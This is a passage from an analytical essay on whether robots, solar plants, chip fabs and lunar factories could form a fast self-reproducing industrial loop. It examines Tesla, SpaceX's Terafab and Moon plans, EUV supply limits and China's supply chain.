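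*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot with simpler parts, built at Cornell University. It is a tower of four identical cubes, each 10 centimetres wide. Each cube contains a small processor, grips its neighbours with electromagnets and has two halves that swivel against each other. The tower bends over, picks up cubes that people have placed at fixed spots, and stacks them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. At that pace, one tower could become a million in under an hour if people supplied the four million cubes. The robot does all the assembly but makes none of the parts, so its doubling time can't be used to estimate how fast a cube factory could grow.

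The RepRap 3D printer can't assemble itself, but according to *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), it prints about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. *RepRap* also estimates that people built about 4,500 of the printers within two and a half years. Starting from one printer, that takes 12 doublings, or one every two and a half months, which is much faster than Binder's fully automated economy. The printers could multiply this quickly because they relied on a far larger industry. With four or five motors each, 4,500 printers need only about 20,000 motors, which people could order.

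Printing more of a printer's parts on other printers could slow production. Printing a bracket may take an hour or more, while an injection-moulding machine makes one in seconds. A company that wanted to make printers quickly would buy the moulded bracket, and the share of parts that the printers make for themselves would fall.

The best-known case of robots making robots is a plant near Mount Fuji owned by the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc. Null and Caulfield (2003) report in the magazine article *Fade to Black* that the plant made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days. Fanuc also makes its own motors and electronic controllers, but it buys precision gearboxes from specialist firms, and chips and metal from other industries. The share of each robot that Fanuc makes itself therefore depends heavily on whether one counts parts, mass or cost.

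A month of operation without people is good evidence that robots can do most of the routine work of building robots. The work suits them because they repeat the same motions on the same parts in a place laid out for the purpose. That month is much weaker evidence that they could repair the plant after a serious breakdown or build a second one.

### Musk's solar and battery plants

Musk's companies are the most explicit attempt to bring the whole chain under common control. Common control would not by itself close the loop, because a company can own a panel factory and still buy every machine in it from other companies.

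At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX were "both separately" working toward making 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year in the United States. He said this would probably take about three years. pv magazine USA (2026) described it as unclear whether he meant 100 gigawatts each or combined.

Very little of that capacity exists so far. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) mentions a new line for home solar panels in Buffalo, New York, with deliveries from early 2026, but gives no capacity. The table of installed capacity in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) covers cars, batteries and storage systems, but not solar panels. The text says Tesla was still choosing and preparing sites, building, and buying equipment for solar and chip plants. In October, Tesla's finance chief listed solar factories among the things the company would spend more on over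 the next few years, according to Liu Rui's *特斯拉财报会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of Tesla's earnings call.

AllMind, which carries a transcript of Tesla's July call, reports that Tesla intends to do everything from refining silicon to finishing panels. If that works, Tesla will make most of what is inside a solar cell but will still buy the furnaces, crystal pullers and saws.

Like the smaller solar breeders, a plant that made 100 gigawatts of panels a year would have to keep the panels from its first 19 months of full production, about 157 gigawatts, to power itself and its suppliers. Musk has described a different use for the panels, powering AI.

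Batteries are further along, and Tesla's July table makes it possible to work out how closed this link is.

| Stage | Yearly capacity (gigawatt-hours of batteries) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cells for vehicles, Texas | More than 40 | In production |
| Cells for storage, Nevada | 7 | Early production |
| Refined lithium, Texas | 30 | Early production |
| Cathode material, Texas | 10 | Early production |

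Cathode material, the lithium compound on the positive side of a cell, makes up a large part of the cell's cost. At full capacity, Tesla could make enough for about a fifth of its cells. The Nevada plant could supply about a seventh of the 49 gigawatt-hours of storage that Tesla installed in the year to June. Both shares are upper limits, because Tesla's figures for plants in early production include capacity it expects to have later.

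These plants are progress toward a closed loop, and by October Tesla was delivering storage units with its own cells. But the upstream stages can be much slower. Tesla was already selling tens of gigawatt-hours of storage a year while it was still learning to make the material inside the cells.

### Optimus

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has moved from prototype to production in the past year. In October 2025, Tesla aimed to start a production line toward the end of 2026 and eventually make a million robots a year, according to Webull's summary of its quarterly earnings call. Tesla then replaced the lines for two car models at its factory in Fremont, California, with robot lines. In its update of 21 October 2026, Tesla said that production had begun and called it an "Early Ramp", according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Tesla gave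 neither a capacity nor a production rate, and said that the robot's design and manufacturing process might still change.

Tesla met its date for starting the line, but it is much less clear when the line will reach a million robots a year. According to Liu, Musk said on the October call that most of the equipment for that output was already in place at Fremont, but that reaching the corresponding pace of 20,000 robots a week would take at least another year. He compared the job to getting ten thousand things right, with the slowest and unluckiest setting the pace.

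The hands are the worst hardware problem, and Musk also wants robots that last longer than a month. He expects Tesla to solve the main problems by the end of 2027 and only then to deliver robots to other companies.

The Fremont line is useful evidence about construction lags. It is nearly complete but will take a year or more to reach its rated output, because its builders are still learning how to make the product. Binder's main case assumes that equipment waits one month on average before it starts work. A second line for the same robot should start faster, but in a fast-growing loop much of the equipment would be newly designed, and delays like this one would be common until the designs settled.

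Tesla makes an unusually large share of its Optimus robot itself, partly out of necessity. Musk told investors in July that car makers could at least buy wheels, mirrors and glass from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain," according to AllMind's transcript. Tesla has therefore had to create one or make the parts. Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the same call with a Chinese translation, adds that a factory in Austin, Texas, will build the next version, with a target of 10 million a year. Tesla plans to make more of that version in-house, including some circuit boards.

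Those targets are large compared with the supply of parts. If the joints use gearboxes in the usual numbers, the Fremont line would need twice the present world supply of the scarcest kinds, and the Austin factory would need 20 times that supply. The robots will also depend on other companies' chip plants for some time. Tesla plans to put its next AI chip, AI5, into Optimus in April 2027. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in advanced chips, will make it.

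Optimus robots do not yet build other robots. Tesla said in its July update that the first units would go to a training centre to collect data and help develop further abilities. Industrial work will follow, starting with dangerous and repetitive jobs. Until Optimus robots do a substantial part of the work at Fremont, the factory's growth will depend on how many people and conventional machines Tesla can put to work there, and more robots will not speed it up.

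EconoTimes also carries a headline in which Musk predicts 100 million humanoids by 2031. If the current pace holds, about 70,000 will have shipped in 2025 and 2026 combined. That total would have to double ten and a half times to reach 100 million by the end of 2031, or once every five to six months for five years. The starting point may be lower, because only 6,000 of the 36,000 humanoids that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted as sold in the first half of 2026 were full-size machines that didn't simply follow a program.

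### Terafab

Terafab, the chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX are planning together, has the largest target and has made the least progress. The companies aim to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, in robots, cars and satellites. In *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*, Kite (2026) reports that the first investment will create 3,000 jobs at a site in Grimes County. At $16.8 billion, that is $5.6 million of capital per job, so the plant will still need workers, though few for its size.

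According to *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* (Tom's Hardware), the completed campus would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. It would make, package and test both processors and memory on one site. Chipmakers normally spread this work over several sites, so Terafab would shorten the path from wafer to finished product. It would also give Musk an in-house source of memory, which he regards as his biggest worry.

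The first phase will probably use a manufacturing process developed by Intel. Such a process consists of thousands of settings and design rules that took years to work out, so if Intel supplies it, Terafab will be importing information as well as machines. Cherney (2026) points out in *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* that it is still unclear how the two companies will work together. Musk also talked with TSMC about cooperation, but later said that Terafab would run the plant itself.

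Musk is aiming for volume production in the third quarter of 2028, but he put "big error bars" on the date and called the schedule very aggressive. Cherney notes that advanced plants in the United States can take three years or more to build. Three years from the announcement in August 2026 would be August 2029, a year after Musk's target.

The first milestone looks doubtful. Musk expects a working test chip in May or June 2027 from a smaller research fab in Austin, where Tesla broke ground in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that the building will take 15 months and the equipment another six. On that schedule, the fab would start processing wafers in about January 2028. Tesla might run a few machines before the rest of the building is ready, and a simple test circuit doesn't need a complete production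 line. But the first EUV machine is due in mid-2027, so it could hardly contribute to a chip that works by June.

Terafab will have to buy its other equipment from outside suppliers too. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Faster delivery to one customer doesn't by itself increase the world's supply of chips, because if ASML's output stays the same, another fab gets its machine later.

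Patel estimates that the chips for one gigawatt take about three and a half of ASML's EUV machines running for a year. The table scales this up to Terafab's terawatt target, and also shows the result if every machine ran at ASML's advertised speed. It uses the average 2025 price of about €240 million per machine.

| To make chips for one terawatt a year | At Patel's speed | At ASML's rated speed |
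|---|---|---|
| EUV machines needed | 3,500 | 1,200 |
| Cost of those machines | €840 billion | €290 billion |
| Years of ASML's possible 2028 output | 32 | 11 |

The world will have about 340 EUV machines at the end of 2026. According to Liu's summary, total investment in Terafab could exceed $100 billion. That is a huge sum for a factory, but it would not cover even the lithography, even if the machines ran at their rated speed. Chips for robots may need fewer exposures than the processors Patel considered, but they would have to need far fewer to change this conclusion.

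So the full target depends on somebody learning to make lithography machines in much larger numbers. Musk has promoted one possible step, producing EUV light with a free-electron laser. This sends fast electrons past rows of magnets, which make them swerve and give off light. One such laser might supply many machines at once, but it would replace the tin droplets, not the mirrors, whose production limits ASML's output today. For now, Terafab plans to use conventional EUV machines.

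Musk's AI business still buys its chips from existing suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* describes a planned training cluster with 440,000 Nvidia processors.

The money and the building work make it likely that some kind of fab will open. They are much weaker evidence that it will make good chips in volume, because the hard part begins after the equipment arrives. They are almost no evidence that the two companies will get the terawatt of chips they would like to have.

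### SpaceX's factories on the Moon

The plan for the Moon in SpaceX's filings is less complete than the closed loop Musk describes. According to Gerut's summary of the filings in *'Pure insanity'* (2026), robots would mine regolith for aluminium, titanium and silicon and use these to build satellites that contain AI computers, but chips and some other materials would come from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher, or mass driver, would accelerate the finished satellites along a track and off the Moon without rockets.

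Many lunar designers have settled on the same division of labour, which makes economic sense. Launching material from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch it from Earth, according to Jaret Matthews, who runs the lunar rover company Astrolab.

But it also ties the output of the lunar factories to deliveries of chips. SpaceX's prospectus, issued before its shares went on sale in June 2026, says that a lunar presence would allow AI computing to grow by something like a terawatt a year, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. If the electronics weighed one kilogram per kilowatt, to assume a round number, that growth would take a million tonnes of electronics a year. Landing that much on the Moon would mean putting about four million tonnes into low Earth orbit, by the ratio that Metzger and colleagues use. SpaceX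 now launches about 2,500 tons a year. Musk wants to reach a million tons with its new rocket, Starship, and eventually 10 million.

On these numbers, even the million-ton target would support only a quarter of a terawatt a year. The lunar factories would save most of the cost of launching solar panels, radiators and frames, but they couldn't multiply the supply of chips.

Several engineers told Gerut that the plan could work. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive who now runs the space company Phantom Space, called it "pure insanity" but also "very feasible", because the metals are there. Cantrell thinks the two-week night will make nuclear power necessary, and wonders whether he will live to see the factories. Matthews expects the plants to be fully robotic and sent up in pieces, and warns about abrasive dust and extreme temperatures. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer who runs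 Turion Space, says Musk is usually a few years late.

All three know the field well, but they run companies that would benefit from more activity in space, and Matthews and Westerdahl used to work for SpaceX. They base their case for feasibility mainly on the presence of the right elements and the physics of launching from the Moon, neither of which was ever the weakest point of lunar factory designs. None of them explains how the robots would turn regolith into precise parts or keep their own joints working.

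SpaceX is more cautious in the section of the filing where it is legally required to list risks to investors. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes its warning that computing in orbit and industry on the Moon rely on unproven technology and may never make money. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that a plan will fail, but this one is consistent with the state of the hardware. The lunar factories would have to come after Starship's first payloads and the first computing satellites. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Starship was still in flight tests, with those payloads expected in the second half of the year and the satellites, built on Earth, as early as 2028.

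### China's industrial chain

China has the largest working version of the loop, though nobody planned it as one. The country makes solar panels, robots and most of the materials for both, and many of the factories are close enough to exchange parts by road.

The International Energy Agency's *Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) put China's share of production above 80% at every stage from purified silicon to finished panels. Musk said at Davos that China could make 1,500 gigawatts of panels a year, which pv magazine USA considers about right. According to the magazine, China installed around 300 gigawatts in 2025, not the more than 1,000 a year that Musk claimed, and was expected to install less than 250 in 2026 after a policy change.

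Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to *World Robotics 2025* by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Chinese companies made 57% of those robots, outselling foreign makers at home for the first time. China also produces just over half of the world's steel and about 60% of its aluminium, according to the World Steel Association and the US Geological Survey.

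| Link | China's position | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Over 80% of world production at every stage | Little apart from some raw materials |
| Industrial robots | 54% of world installations, 57% of them Chinese-made | Some precision screws and high-end machine tools |
| Humanoid robots | Over 97% of world shipments in early 2026 | Nvidia processors in many models |
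| Steel | Just over half of world production | Most of the iron ore |
| Rare-earth metals | Over 90% of world refining | Part of the ore |
| Advanced chips | 7-nanometre production | Lithography machines |

China's solar fleet may already produce enough energy to reproduce itself. The National Energy Administration counted about 1,200 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025. With Binder's energy payback time of 1.57 years, those panels generate enough energy each year to build about 760 gigawatts of new ones, two and a half times what China installed in 2025. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because much of China is less sunny than the site Binder assumes. In practice, the industry's silicon and aluminium plants use a lot of coal power, and the panels' electricity goes to every kind of customer.

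The gap between 1,500 gigawatts of capacity and 300 gigawatts of installations at home also bears on how fast industry can grow. Exports account for part of the gap, but many factories have stood partly idle and could have made far more panels if there had been buyers. This supports Binder's view that industry can expand much faster than usual when there is a reason to, at least for a product with settled technology and many equipment suppliers. It also shows that a large, nearly complete supply chain doesn't start to grow explosively on its own. With people still doing much of the work and demand limiting production, extra panels lead to lower prices and losses instead of more factories.

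Some gaps in China's chain are harder to close than others. Iron ore is the easiest. China imported about 1.24 billion tonnes in 2024 because foreign ore is richer, but it could mine more of its own poorer ore at a higher cost. Ball screws and machine tools are harder, though Chinese firms already make less precise versions and have been improving quickly. Lithography is the hardest, and China's slow progress with it is a warning for Terafab. Terafab has less experience and plans to do several of these things at once, although it can buy the lithography machines that China can't.

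Labour is the other large gap, and it affects every row of the table. China had about two million industrial robots at work in 2024, more than any other country, but its factories still employed more than 100 million people, or roughly 50 for every robot.
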